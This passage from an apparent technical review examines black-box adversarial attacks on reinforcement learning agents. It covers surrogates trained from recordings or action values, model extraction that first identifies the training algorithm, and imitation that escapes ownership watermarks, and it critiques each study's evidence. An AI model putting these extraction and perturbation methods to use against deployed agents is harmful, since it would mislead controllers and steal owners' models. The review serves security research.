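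Reversing such a choice may do little harm. In the timing attack, about seven forced mistakes ended the episode within ten steps, yet here the DQN victim changed its action 175 times in episodes that Behzadan and Hsu describe as 500 steps long. The victim may have kept acting on the true readings while the experimenters recorded what it would have done on the false ones, or it may have acted on the false readings, but mostly when either push would have kept the pole up. Their proposed defense relies on such moments, since it has the agent choose at random among actions that would lower its return only slightly. Because they report no return for this attack, the transfers show that the victim can be misled, but not that it drops the pole.

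The experiment also doesn't compare the attack with random noise, and this omission matters more in CartPole than in Atari. CartPole has only four inputs, so the gradient-sign method can produce only 16 patterns of plus and minus ε, ignoring gradients of exactly zero. If one pattern pushes the victim toward "left", the opposite pattern will usually push it toward "right". An attacker who picks the signs at random will therefore push the victim in the intended direction about half the time, though often not as far as the best pattern would.

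In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested random noise on a cart-pole agent trained with a variant of DQN. At each step they drew several random perturbations and kept the one that led the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value. This did more damage than the gradient-sign attack of Huang and colleagues, but it used the agent's own Q-values, so a black-box attacker could not copy it exactly. Their strongest attack used a gradient aimed at the worst action and also tried several sizes of perturbation. For agents that see images, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* found adversarial perturbations an order of magnitude more effective than noise. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) compares a surrogate trained on 5,000 steps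 with several kinds of noise.

### How much the surrogate owes to the recordings

The attacker has to observe only a few thousand steps, but these are only part of the surrogate's training data. After pre-training on the recorded steps, a DQfD agent plays the game and learns from its own rewards. Behzadan and Hsu's training curves for the surrogates with 5,000 recorded steps run to 100,000 steps, which is twenty times the length of the recording and as many as the DQN victim needed for its entire training. The recordings influence training more than that ratio suggests, because DQfD never deletes them from its replay memory and samples them disproportionately often.

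Practice in the simulator can also make the surrogate a worse copy. DQfD applies the margin term only to the recordings, so in its own games the agent learns whatever earns the most reward. Hester and colleagues wanted agents that could outperform their demonstrators, and theirs surpassed the best human demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games. An attacker instead needs a surrogate that makes the same choices as the victim, including the bad ones, and longer practice may make its choices differ more from the victim's.

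A surrogate trained in the same simulator without any recordings would have shown how much the recordings add. In a game this easy, such a surrogate might do quite well. *The Difficulty of Cartpole* (2020) reports that 50 of 2,000 small, untrained networks with random weights kept the pole up for the full 200 steps allowed. Two competent players may agree on most pushes simply because the pole is falling one way. Simulator practice alone can't easily explain why transfers rose with the length of the recording, at least if every surrogate practiced for the same time. But it could account for a good part of the 15% that the PPO2 surrogate reached with only 1,000 recorded steps.

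Behzadan and Hsu do not report how often the surrogates' actions matched the victims', nor do they compare DQfD with behavior cloning. DQfD might do better, since after pre-training alone it scored higher than supervised imitation in 31 of the 42 Atari games. Hester and colleagues credit the value-learning terms with helping it generalize. But higher game scores don't necessarily mean closer agreement with the victim, which is what an attacker needs.

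The Atari demonstrators were also people, and supervised imitation often failed to reproduce their choices even on its own training data. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may use information missing from the agent's input. A trained agent acts only on its input, so it should be easier to clone. Saleh and colleagues cloned their traffic-signal controller by plain supervised learning. The clone matched 99% of the controller's choices when it saw everything the controller saw, and 79% when it saw only one approach road.

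## Surrogates fitted to the victim's action values

A behavior clone learns only which action the victim chose. An attacker who also sees the victim's scores for the actions it rejected can learn much more about how a false observation would change the choice. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues used these scores in an attack they named obs-imi-bb, short for an imitation attack on the observations of a black-box victim.

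### What the chosen action hides

Suppose a self-driving car can steer left, go straight or steer right, and its DQN reads how far the car is to the right of the lane's center. Here are the Q-values at two positions:

| Distance right of center | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | Left |
| 0.2 m | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 | Left |

These two decisions look identical in a log of actions, but an attacker who has the scores can see that the second was nearly a tie between left and straight. The lead of "left" over "straight" fell from 0.6 to 0.1 as the distance fell by 10 cm. If that trend continues, a false reading that places the car another 2 cm closer to the center would make it go straight.

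The attacker's gradient depends on rates of change like this one, and recorded actions show a change only where the victim's choice flips.

### Training on the scores

The attacker collects pairs (sᵢ, qᵢ), where sᵢ is a short sequence of observations and qᵢ lists the victim's Q-values, one for each action. The surrogate produces its own list q̂ᵢ, and training minimizes

L = Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) ln [pᵢ(a) / p̂ᵢ(a)], with pᵢ = softmax(qᵢ/τ) and p̂ᵢ = softmax(q̂ᵢ)

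This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. With τ = 1, the car's Q-values at 0.2 m become probabilities of about 46% for left, 42% for straight and 11% for right. A surrogate that gave left 80% and the others 10% each would already choose the victim's action. Behavior cloning would push the 80% higher, but this loss pulls it down toward 46%.

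The temperature τ controls how much of the near-tie remains in the targets. At τ = 0.1, the targets give left 73% and straight 27% at 0.2 m, and they give left more than 99% at 0.3 m. As τ approaches zero, the targets become plain labels and the method becomes behavior cloning. A very high τ gives all actions nearly equal probability. The best setting depends on how far apart the victim's Q-values are, and in many games they are close together because a player can correct one poor move with the next. Xiao and colleagues do not report their temperature or how many pairs they collected.

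The surrogate learns only the differences between the victim's Q-values. Adding 100 to every Q-value leaves the softmax unchanged, so the surrogate learns nothing about whether the car is safe or about to crash. This doesn't affect the gradient-sign attack that Xiao and colleagues then run on the surrogate, because that attack also works on the softmax.

The training method comes from policy distillation, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2015 to transfer a trained agent's policy to another network. To use it as an attack, the attacker must be able to see the victim's scores. Xiao and colleagues class obs-imi-bb as needing query access, but the loss doesn't require the attacker to choose the inputs, so a log that included the scores would also work. In the version of their paper published in 2022, they suggest that an attacker could query an agent shipped to customers as an executable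 file or offered as an online service. Either might return only the chosen action, in which case the attacker would have to use cloning instead.

An attacker who can query the victim for scores could also attack without a surrogate. Raising and lowering each pixel slightly and comparing the scores gives an estimate of the victim's own gradient, but this takes 14,112 queries for each 84 by 84 pixel frame. With a surrogate, the attacker makes the queries before the attack and can then produce perturbations in real time.

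### Results on five tasks

Xiao and colleagues attacked DQN agents in Pong, the Atari racing game Enduro and the driving simulator TORCS. They also attacked two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, controlled by DDPG, an algorithm whose policy outputs continuous actions. With observations scaled from 0 to 1, the attack could change each number by at most 0.005 or 0.01 in the Atari games and robot tasks, and by at most 0.05 or 0.1 in TORCS. A change of 0.05 is about 13 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. The paper gives the loss only for a list of Q-values and does not explain how the attack handles continuous actions.

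Xiao and colleagues mainly compared the copies with agents trained from scratch on the same task, as in the black-box attack of Huang and colleagues. For each method, they tried one surrogate with the victim's architecture and one with a different architecture. In TORCS, attacks using either copy did more damage than attacks using either agent trained from scratch, even when only the latter shared the victim's architecture.

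The architectures were similar, however. In TORCS, the two networks had the same convolutional layers, but one had an extra 128-unit layer near the output. In Pong and Enduro, they differed only in their number of filters. An attacker who guessed a different kind of network might do worse, and the paper does not report how much a matching architecture helped the copies.

For the other four tasks, the 2019 paper charts the results but does not discuss how the copies compared with new agents. The 2022 version leaves out the imitation attack but gives rewards for attacks using new agents and for white-box attacks, both with the gradient-sign method. Lower rewards mean more damage, so the gap between the two suggests how much a copy could have improved on a new agent.

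| Task | Budget | No attack | White-box attack | New agent as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 or 0.01 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −14.0 |
| Enduro | 0.005 or 0.01 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| TORCS | 0.05 | 571.4 | 5.8 | 45.2 |
| TORCS | 0.1 | 571.4 | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257.1 | 3,447.6 | 2,149.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257.1 | 980.1 | 1,021.5 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061.4 | 1,703.0 | 1,736.8 |
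| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061.4 | 1,687.2 | 1,694.4 |

The paper describes all of these as totals over the first 500 frames. But the robots' unattacked rewards match the 2019 figures for full episodes of 1,000 steps, so the robot rows probably cover full episodes.

In most rows, attacks computed from a new agent did almost as much damage as attacks computed from the victim's own gradients. In HalfCheetah they did more at the smaller budget, which can happen because the gradient-sign method pushes the victim away from its preferred action without selecting the most harmful alternative. The white-box attack's largest advantages, in Enduro and in TORCS at the smaller budget, were only about 7% of the unattacked reward. If the 2019 victims were similar, copying them could not have done much more damage than using a new agent in any of the five tasks, at least at these budgets.

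In the 2022 experiments, Xiao and colleagues also tested noise by adding the same random pattern to every TORCS frame after the tenth. The reward was 581.7 at a budget of 0.05 and 583.6 at 0.1, slightly above the reward with no attack. Fresh noise in each frame might do more harm, but perturbation size alone does not seem to explain the damage from the attacks.

It is unclear whether the scores made the copies better, because Xiao and colleagues did not train a behavior clone on the same observations for comparison. According to *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, perturbations lose strength when they transfer because the surrogate's gradients do not line up with the victim's decisions and because the perturbations overfit the surrogate. Scores should help align the gradients, since they show how the victim's preferences change from one observation to the next, but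 they don't obviously reduce the overfitting.

### Estimating values from recorded play

Few outsiders will see an agent's action values, but many could work out what it is rewarded for. In *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper (2021) tried to recover a victim's Q-function from recorded play and a known reward function, without querying the victim. Casper used this method, Black-box Adversarial Q Estimation (BAQE), to give the estimated values as extra input to an opposing team being trained in simulated football, but did not use it to perturb observations.

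BAQE trains two networks against each other. An imitator proposes an action for each recorded situation, and a discriminator tries to tell the proposal from the victim's real action. The discriminator computes

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π̂(a | s))

where π̂ is the imitator's policy. With ideal training, f becomes the logarithm of the probability that the victim takes action a in state s. Casper builds f from the known reward and a new function h, which is supposed to become the victim's Q-function:

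f = r(s) + γ h(s′, a′) − h(s, a)

The thesis also prints this formula with the two h terms exchanged. Casper compares the two actions with s, s′ and a′ held fixed, so only h(s, a) can distinguish the victim's action from the imitator's. In the formula above, h(s, a) has a minus sign, which would give low values to the actions the victim prefers. The exchanged version gives them high values, as a Q-function normally would, but it discounts the current value instead of the next one. In that version, h may rank the victim's actions correctly, but the derivation doesn't show that h equals the victim's Q-values. Casper notes that an opponent can learn from experience to correct for biased estimates. But a gradient-sign attack would use the estimates without correcting them.

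The imitators trained with BAQE did not copy the victim closely. In two trials, their most likely action out of 19 matched the victim's 36% and 27% of the time. Imitators trained with a simpler discriminator, with no value estimate, reached 67% in both trials. Casper suspects that using the known reward was part of the problem, because the victims did not play as if they were maximizing it. Agreement was higher in early experiments that learned a reward function instead. Some evidence suggested that opponents learned faster with the BAQE estimates, but Casper trained only two opponents per condition, against weak victims.

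Robust Sarsa estimates the values more directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, developed it to test agents with continuous actions. The older Sarsa algorithm takes its name from the data it uses, which are a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. From the victim's recorded steps, the attacker trains a network Q to minimize

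[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

Robust Sarsa adds a penalty when a small change in the action, such as 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, changes Q sharply. It does this because the attack follows the slope of Q with respect to the action, and a jagged Q-function would give misleading slopes.

In their survey, Schott and colleagues list Robust Sarsa as a way to extend gradient attacks to black-box victims, alongside the imitation attack of Behzadan and Hsu, which used Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations. The value network does come from the victim's behavior and rewards alone. But the original paper calls the attack white-box, and the way it computes perturbations shows why. If the true state is s₀, the attacker searches for a false state s that lowers Q(s₀, π(s)). The first input stays at s₀ because a false reading doesn't move the robot. The false state affects the value only through the action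 it causes, so the gradient is a product:

(∂Q/∂a) · (∂π/∂s)

The learned network supplies the first factor. The second is the derivative of the victim's own policy, and computing it requires the policy network's weights. Robust Sarsa therefore still needs the victim's policy network, but it does not need the victim's value network, which is useful against PPO agents because they do not learn a Q-function.

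An error in the second factor, how the victim's action changes with its observation, can defeat the attack even if Q is accurate. Suppose that, according to an accurate Q, more torque would make a robot fall, and the attacker believes that a higher tilt reading makes the robot apply more torque. If the robot applies less instead, raising the reading makes it less likely to fall.

When the victim's gradients are available, using estimated action values can make an attack much more effective. Zhang and colleagues compared Robust Sarsa, which uses these estimates, with an attack that changes the victim's action as much as possible, whether or not the change is harmful. They tested both on a PPO agent controlling Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with a budget of 0.05 on normalized readings. The average reward was 4,619.5 without an attack, 4,480.0 with random noise, 4,469.1 under the action-change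 attack and 913.7 under Robust Sarsa. In Hopper, with a budget of 0.075, the reward was 1,505.2 under the action-change attack and 779.4 under Robust Sarsa. The two results were much closer in Humanoid, a more complex robot, at 1,140.3 and 1,036.0 respectively.

A black-box version could replace π with a behavior clone and train both networks on the same recordings, if the recordings included rewards. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) evaluates the two ideas only as separate attacks. One is Robust Sarsa. The other computes perturbations that change a clone's action as much as possible, then transfers them to the victim. For Robust Sarsa, the researchers trained 30 value functions per victim with different settings and reported the most damaging result. A real attacker would have to test the candidates on the victim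 to find the best one, or choose one without testing.

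## Extracting a model by first guessing how it was trained

An outsider may be able to work out which algorithm trained a victim agent without seeing its action values or rewards. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built an attack that identifies the training algorithm from the victim's actions, then uses that algorithm to train a surrogate that imitates the victim. They were mainly concerned with the theft of commercial products, and misleading the victim was one of two uses they tried for the surrogate.

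The attacker can run the victim in its normal environment and see its observations and actions. Anyone who buys a robot has this kind of access. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture, weights, training algorithm or settings. Both stages involve training agents in the environment, so the attacker also needs a working version of it.

### What counts as a successful copy

Chen and colleagues set two goals for extraction. Accuracy extraction requires the copy to earn about as much reward as the victim, which is enough for a thief who wants a working product. Fidelity extraction requires the copy to act as the victim does, mistakes included, and an attacker who computes perturbations on the copy depends on this similarity.

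Let s₁, …, s_T be the states of an episode, a*ᵢ the victim's action in state sᵢ, and aᵢ the copy's action in the same state. The attack succeeds if, for every such sequence of states,

|E[Σᵢ r(sᵢ, a*ᵢ)] − E[Σᵢ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)]| ≤ δ

E[d({a*₁, …, a*_T}, {a₁, …, a_T})] ≤ ξ

Here r is the reward, E is an expected value, and d measures the distance between two probability distributions. δ is the tolerance for accuracy, and ξ is the tolerance for fidelity.

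Both inequalities compare the policies on a fixed sequence of states. That is reasonable for fidelity but not for reward, because a wrong action changes the states that follow. In CartPole, every step earns 1 whatever the agent does, so any two policies collect T on the same T states. A policy that always pushes left would satisfy the first inequality with δ = 0, even when compared with a perfect policy, though it would soon drop the pole if it played on its own. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues instead measured the copy's return in episodes it played itself.

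The paper also states a theorem that an attacker with a good enough imitation learning algorithm can carry out this kind of extraction under three conditions. One condition has its inequality backwards. If the imitation error is at most ε_δ, the copy meets the fidelity tolerance ξ when ε_δ ≤ ξ, but the paper requires ξ ≤ ε_δ. This doesn't affect the experiments, which set the two equal. Another condition assumes that the reward at stake wherever the policies act differently is less than δ, which is most of what the accuracy half of the theorem is supposed to prove. The proof also counts only the copy's reward on those steps, so it misses any loss when the victim scores a point there and the copy does not.

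The attacker guesses the algorithm because of the remaining condition, which requires the imitator to search the same hypothesis class (the set of possible policies) as the victim's training did. A network's architecture determines which policies it can represent, and the algorithm affects which of them training reaches. Chen and colleagues nevertheless take the condition to mean that the attacker must use the victim's training algorithm. By default, four of their five algorithms used networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons in CartPole, so an attacker could satisfy the condition with the wrong algorithm. Experiments can test whether using the right one helps.

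### Recognizing an algorithm from 200 actions

The five candidate algorithms were DQN, A2C, PPO, and two relatives of A2C, ACER and ACKTR. For both CartPole and Pong, Chen and colleagues trained agents with each algorithm from different random seeds and kept 50 per algorithm whose returns passed a threshold. They then recorded 50 action sequences from each of these agents, which gave 12,500 labeled sequences per game.

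The classifier is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. It receives the victim's actions, such as "left, left, right", but not the observations that prompted them. After 200 actions, it gives a probability for each training algorithm, and the attacker picks the most probable one. To reduce the effect of chance, the attacker can run the victim several times and take the most common prediction.

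The table shows how often the classifier was right. The Pong figures come from the version that Chen, Guo and colleagues published in 2021 under the same title. The third column covers CartPole victims whose networks had one more hidden layer than the agents in the classifier's training data.

| Victim's algorithm | CartPole | CartPole, extra layer | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 82% | 72% | 68% |
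| PPO | 99% | 65% | 86% |
| ACER | 54% | 59% | 99% |
| ACKTR | 82% | 66% | 93% |
| DQN | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| Average | 82.4% | 71.6% | 89.2% |

Random guessing would be 20% accurate. A network that did not read the actions in sequence averaged 60% accuracy in CartPole, and two older methods, a support vector machine and a random forest, averaged about 45%. In most of its CartPole mistakes, the recurrent network confused related algorithms. It labeled 28% of the ACER sequences as A2C and 19% as ACKTR.

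The first and last columns probably overstate what an attacker could expect. Chen and colleagues randomly split the sequences 80/20 into training and test sets, without keeping each agent's sequences together. With 50 sequences per agent, nearly every agent in the test set would also have supplied training examples, so the classifier could score well by recognizing individual agents.

The tests with changed settings are more convincing because they used newly trained victims. Average accuracy in CartPole was 79% when the victims' learning rate was 50% higher than the default, 78.4% when it was 20% lower, and 80% when they trained for twice as long. The extra layer lowered accuracy the most, mainly for PPO. These victims still seem to have been trained with OpenAI Baselines, the same software library used to produce the classifier's training data. Another programmer's version of PPO might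 produce agents with different habits.

Chen and colleagues examined what the classifier relied on using LIME, a tool that alters parts of an input and records how the prediction changes. In Pong, the classifier associated early "up" moves with A2C, early "down" moves with ACKTR and early idling with DQN. An agent's first few moves may have little effect on the score, which would allow arbitrary habits to form. It is hard to tell whether such habits come from the algorithm or are specific to the individual agents, because the analysis used sequences from the classifier's own training data.

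### Training a copy to fool a second network

For the imitation stage, Chen and colleagues used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Like Casper's BAQE, it trains an imitator against a discriminator. The imitator, called the generator, is the copy itself, a policy that learns by the algorithm identified in the first stage. Training repeats four steps:

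1. The copy plays in the environment, and the attacker records its observations and actions.
2. The discriminator receives these records mixed with the victim's and estimates D(s, a), the probability that an observation and action came from the victim.
3. The discriminator updates its weights to make better estimates.
4. The copy updates its policy to behave in ways that earn a higher D.

The discriminator's loss is

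L_D = −E_victim[log D(s, a)] − E_copy[log(1 − D(s, a))]

When D is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 for a pair from the victim and about 2.3 for a pair from the copy, so training lowers D for the copy's pairs. The formula printed in the paper has victim and copy swapped. As printed, it would train the discriminator to give the copy's behavior a high D, and then reward the copy for being easy to recognize.

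When the copy succeeds, the discriminator can do no better than chance. The overall objective is

min_G d_JS(ρ_G ‖ ρ_π*) − R(G)

where ρ_G and ρ_π* describe how often the copy and the victim meet each combination of state and action. The Jensen-Shannon divergence d_JS is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and R is a regularizing term.

Because ρ includes the states an agent reaches, the copy also has to reach the same states as the victim. Suppose a CartPole victim keeps the cart near the center and the copy lets it drift to the right. The discriminator can tell them apart by the cart's position alone, even if every push the copy makes is sensible. GAIL therefore accounts for the effect of actions on later states, which the theorem leaves out. But the copy has to act in the environment throughout training, so an attacker with only recordings cannot use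 this method as described and would need something like behavior cloning instead.

Because one imitation run may not produce a good player, Chen and colleagues have the attacker repeat the process until the copy's return is at least as high as the victim's. This selects for accuracy, meaning how well the copy plays. A copy can pass while playing differently from the victim, and may fail if it reproduces the victim's weaknesses too closely. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the victim's steps GAIL received, so the amount of data they used cannot be compared with the 1,000 to 5,000 steps that Behzadan and Hsu recorded.

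### How closely the copies behaved like the victim

In the introduction to the 2021 version, Chen and colleagues claim 100% accuracy and 97% fidelity "for various tasks and algorithms", but their imitation experiments covered only CartPole, with PPO and DQN as the copy's algorithm. They ran the imitation 30 times and found that copies often reached high returns when their algorithm matched the victim's and rarely did when it differed. In one example where the victim and the copy both used PPO, the first imitation attempt fell short of the victim's return and the second reached it.

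This is the main evidence that guessing the algorithm helps imitation, and it is a little surprising. Researchers first developed imitation learning for human demonstrators, whose skills did not come from PPO or DQN. CartPole is also so easy that a competent imitator should learn it whichever algorithm trained the victim. The failures may be due more to unstable training than to a need to match algorithms. The example of a mismatch is also unclear, because the victim's algorithm is ACER in the text but DQN in the chart.

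To measure fidelity, Chen and colleagues showed the victim and the copy the same states, sampled 100 actions from each, and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of actions. For PPO, the divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states, close to the result of comparing the victim with itself. In the same test, an agent trained from scratch with the victim's algorithm often chose actions that differed widely from the victim's. In CartPole, imitation therefore produced a much closer match than using the right algorithm alone.

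Two agents with a divergence below 0.05 can still disagree in ways that matter to an attacker. If one agent pushes left 41% of the time in some state and another does so 59% of the time, their divergence is under 0.05, yet they prefer opposite actions. An attacker would especially want the copy to be accurate in near-ties like this. DQN always takes its highest-valued action, so its divergence from a copy only shows whether the two choose the same action. Chen and colleagues report that the copies agreed with the victim in most states but give no percentage.

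### The transfer test in Pong

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the method improves perturbation attacks. For each algorithm, they used the fast gradient sign method on a Pong agent they had full access to, generating 1,000 perturbed observations with ε = 0.15, and showed these to victims trained with each of the five algorithms. They repeated every experiment three times. The table gives the average percentage of perturbations that succeeded.

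| Victim | A2C surrogate | PPO surrogate | ACER surrogate | ACKTR surrogate | DQN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 62 | 13 | 30 | 9.2 | 13 |
| PPO | 12 | 16 | 15 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| ACER | 17 | 8.5 | 62 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| ACKTR | 30 | 22 | 22 | 42 | 15 |
| DQN | 16 | 9.6 | 12 | 5.3 | 24 |

Every victim was most vulnerable to perturbations from a surrogate trained with the same algorithm. Attacks succeeded 41% of the time on average when the algorithms matched and 13% when they differed. Matching made a large difference against ACER victims but almost none against PPO victims, where an ACER surrogate did nearly as well as a PPO one.

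These rates and the classifier's results in Pong give a rough estimate of how much the first stage helps. If each algorithm is equally common among victims, an attacker who uses the classifier to choose a surrogate would succeed about 37% of the time, compared with 28% for always using an ACER surrogate and 19% for choosing at random. The advantage would shrink if the classifier did worse on unfamiliar agents.

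The test does not show that imitation helps. Chen and colleagues introduce it as a test of extracted models, but when they describe how they made the perturbations, they call the source agents "shadow" models, their term for agents that the attacker trains independently. They also describe imitation with only two of the five algorithms, and only in CartPole. The agents in the table may therefore all have learned Pong from scratch. If those in the matching pairs did imitate the victim, the comparison does not separate the advantage of sharing an algorithm from that of copying the policy.

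In either case, the results lack a comparison between an imitated surrogate and one trained independently with the same algorithm. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations transfer better between agents trained with the same algorithm, even when neither imitates the other. That effect alone could produce the pattern in the table. Chen and colleagues' own explanation, that agents from the same algorithm family have more similar gradients, doesn't involve imitation either.

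The success rates are also hard to compare with those of other attacks. The paper does not state the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.15 is 150 times the 0.001 that often halved returns in the white-box attacks of Huang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size, and they do not report how much the attacks lowered the victims' scores. Atari Pong has six actions but only three ways to move the paddle, so if success means any change of action, some successes would have had no effect on play.

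They attribute the low rates against PPO to its greater robustness, citing Huang and colleagues. But Huang and colleagues tested only DQN, A3C and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. A white-box attack on each victim would have shown whether PPO was hard to mislead in general or only through a surrogate.

### Copying an agent without its watermark

Chen and colleagues also tried using extraction to escape a watermark, a hidden behavior that lets an owner identify a stolen agent. They used the scheme from *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019). During training, the owner sometimes puts the agent through a set sequence of unusual states and teaches it a fixed response. To check a suspect agent, the owner presents the same sequence and looks for that response.

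Chen and colleagues watermarked three CartPole agents for each of three algorithms, A2C, PPO and DQN. The watermark was a sequence of five states that never occur in ordinary play, each with a prescribed push of the cart. The right push earned a reward of 1, and a wrong one ended the episode with a reward of −1. GAIL copies of these agents matched the originals' returns in the normal game but behaved quite differently from them in the watermark test.

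The result follows almost directly from the design, because a copy that learns from normal play never sees the five states and so cannot learn the responses to them. Behzadan and Hsu had also designed the watermark for cases where someone takes the policy itself, which they distinguished from replication by imitation. The experiment confirms that imitation gets around the watermark without the imitator having to find or remove anything.

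The same result reveals a risk for an attacker who wants to mislead the victim. A large perturbation can create an observation outside normal play, and even a copy that matches the victim throughout normal play may respond to that observation differently.

*FLARE* (2023), which proposes a way to fingerprint agents, points out that checking a watermark that relies on special states requires a separate environment, and that an agent may not retain such a watermark while learning a complex task. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) puts the mark in ordinary behavior instead. It protects systems that assign tasks to language-model agents by making them favor some agents over others that could do the same job. A copy trained on these assignments tends to learn the preference. In one comparison on unfamiliar tasks, the extraction rate after copying was 9.86% for an older watermark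 and substantially higher for DUOW. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) describes a mark for robot policies that an owner can recover from the robot's movements, but lists distillation, in which a new policy learns from the old one's outputs, as a limit of the method.

### Earlier and later extraction attacks

Behzadan and Hsu published their CartPole attack in June 2019 and described it as model extraction by imitation learning. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call their own 2020 attack the first extraction attack on deep reinforcement learning, and they cite Behzadan and Hsu's watermarking paper but not the CartPole one. Chen and colleagues' use of actions to identify the training algorithm does appear to be new, as do their formal definitions and direct measurement of fidelity.

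Research on extraction has grown slowly since then. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such attacks as still limited, partly because deployed agents usually reveal only their chosen actions.

*Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (2023) goes further in reconstructing how the victim was trained. The attacker has side information about the optimization problem the designers solved to produce the controller. Before seeing the victim act, the attacker solves that problem to generate candidate controllers. The attacker then observes a small number of the victim's states and actions and rules out the candidates that don't fit. In two sets of simulated tasks, this produced close estimates of the controller. The attack needs less data from the victim because the side information supplies much of what the attacker would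 otherwise have to learn by observation.

*Stealthy Imitation* (2024), by contrast, needs neither the training algorithm nor the environment. The attacker sends the victim made-up observations, records its actions and trains a copy by behavior cloning. The difficulty is choosing observations that resemble those the victim meets in normal use. The researchers found that a victim is harder to imitate when the made-up observations match its usual ones, so the attacker can use the difficulty of imitation to choose better observations. Across varied control tasks, the method consistently outperformed earlier ways of copying a model without its data, which the researchers had adapted to policies. They also propose a countermeasure that makes the attack much less effective.

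## Predicting the victim's next actions with a sequence model

Most of the attackers described so far needed either a working version of the victim's task or the ability to run the victim on demand. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues tried to attack without either. Their attacker does not know the victim's weights, architecture or training algorithm. It records the trained victim in normal operation and uses the recordings to train a surrogate that predicts the victim's next action or next ten actions.

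"Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information" (2019) describes its attack as the first fully black-box attack on a reinforcement learning agent, though earlier that year Inkawhich and colleagues had attacked Atari agents using only recorded observations and actions. Its more important contribution was to compare the attack with random noise, which lowered the victims' scores about as much.

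### What the surrogate reads and predicts

A plain behavior clone maps the current observation to an action, which can leave out information the victim uses. An Atari agent, for example, usually receives the last four frames together, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. An attacker who doesn't know how far back the victim looks can give the surrogate a longer history and let training determine which parts of it matter. The surrogate of Zhao and colleagues is a function

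(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₘ₋₁) = f(Aₜ₋₁, Sₜ₋₁, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the current observation, Sₜ₋₁ contains the previous n observations, and Aₜ₋₁ contains the previous n actions. The output is a list of m actions, starting with the one the victim is about to take. Zhao and colleagues used m = 1 and m = 10.

The design comes from machine translation, where a sequence-to-sequence network turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another. The network here has a separate branch for each of its three inputs. Two branches use LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, to process the past observations and past actions in order, and a simpler branch processes the current observation. Each branch condenses its input into a list of numbers. The network makes m copies of each list, adds the lists from the three branches together, and passes the result through a final layer that outputs all m actions at once.

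The attacker also has to decide how long the history should be. Zhao and colleagues had no formula for the best length, so they tried every length up to 50. They trained a network for each length for only 5 passes through the data, kept the length that gave the most accurate predictions on held-out data, and then trained a network with that length for 500 passes. The short runs were enough because differences in accuracy between good and bad lengths appeared early in training. The whole search took about 250 passes, half as many as the final training.

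To attack, Zhao and colleagues compute the gradient of the surrogate's output with respect to sₜ. They leave the two histories unchanged because the victim has already received the earlier observations and may have stored them. If an Atari victim stacks its own frames, the attacker can change only the newest frame, which holds 7,056 of the 28,224 pixel values in the stack. When the attack continues, all four frames in the stack are altered from the fourth step on, but the attacker designed three of them to change earlier decisions.

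A surrogate that takes history as input may also learn to ignore the current observation. If a Pong victim usually keeps moving its paddle in the same direction for several frames, a surrogate could predict most moves by repeating the last one. It would be accurate, but its output would barely respond to the current frame, which is the only input the attacker can change. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much each input contributed to the predictions. In CartPole, the search chose a history of 50 steps, the longest it allowed. This is odd because the four current readings already describe the full state, so a DQN that acts on them does not need earlier ones.

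### How accurate the predictions were

Zhao and colleagues recorded 500 episodes and held back 10% of the data for evaluation. In CartPole, 500 complete episodes would be at least 100,000 steps, compared with the 5,000 or fewer that Behzadan and Hsu recorded. The table shows how accurately the surrogate predicted a DQN victim's actions, with the history length in parentheses.

| Game | Next action | Next ten actions |
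|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 93% (50 steps) | 83% (50 steps) |
| Space Invaders | 86% (10 steps) | 82% (5 steps) |
| Pong | 97% (2 steps) | 97% (10 steps) |

Zhao and colleagues claim more than 80% accuracy for victims trained with three different algorithms, but these figures cover only DQN. They also don't say how they scored the ten-action predictions. If they counted each action separately and errors were independent, 83% accuracy would mean that the surrogate got all ten right only about 16% of the time.

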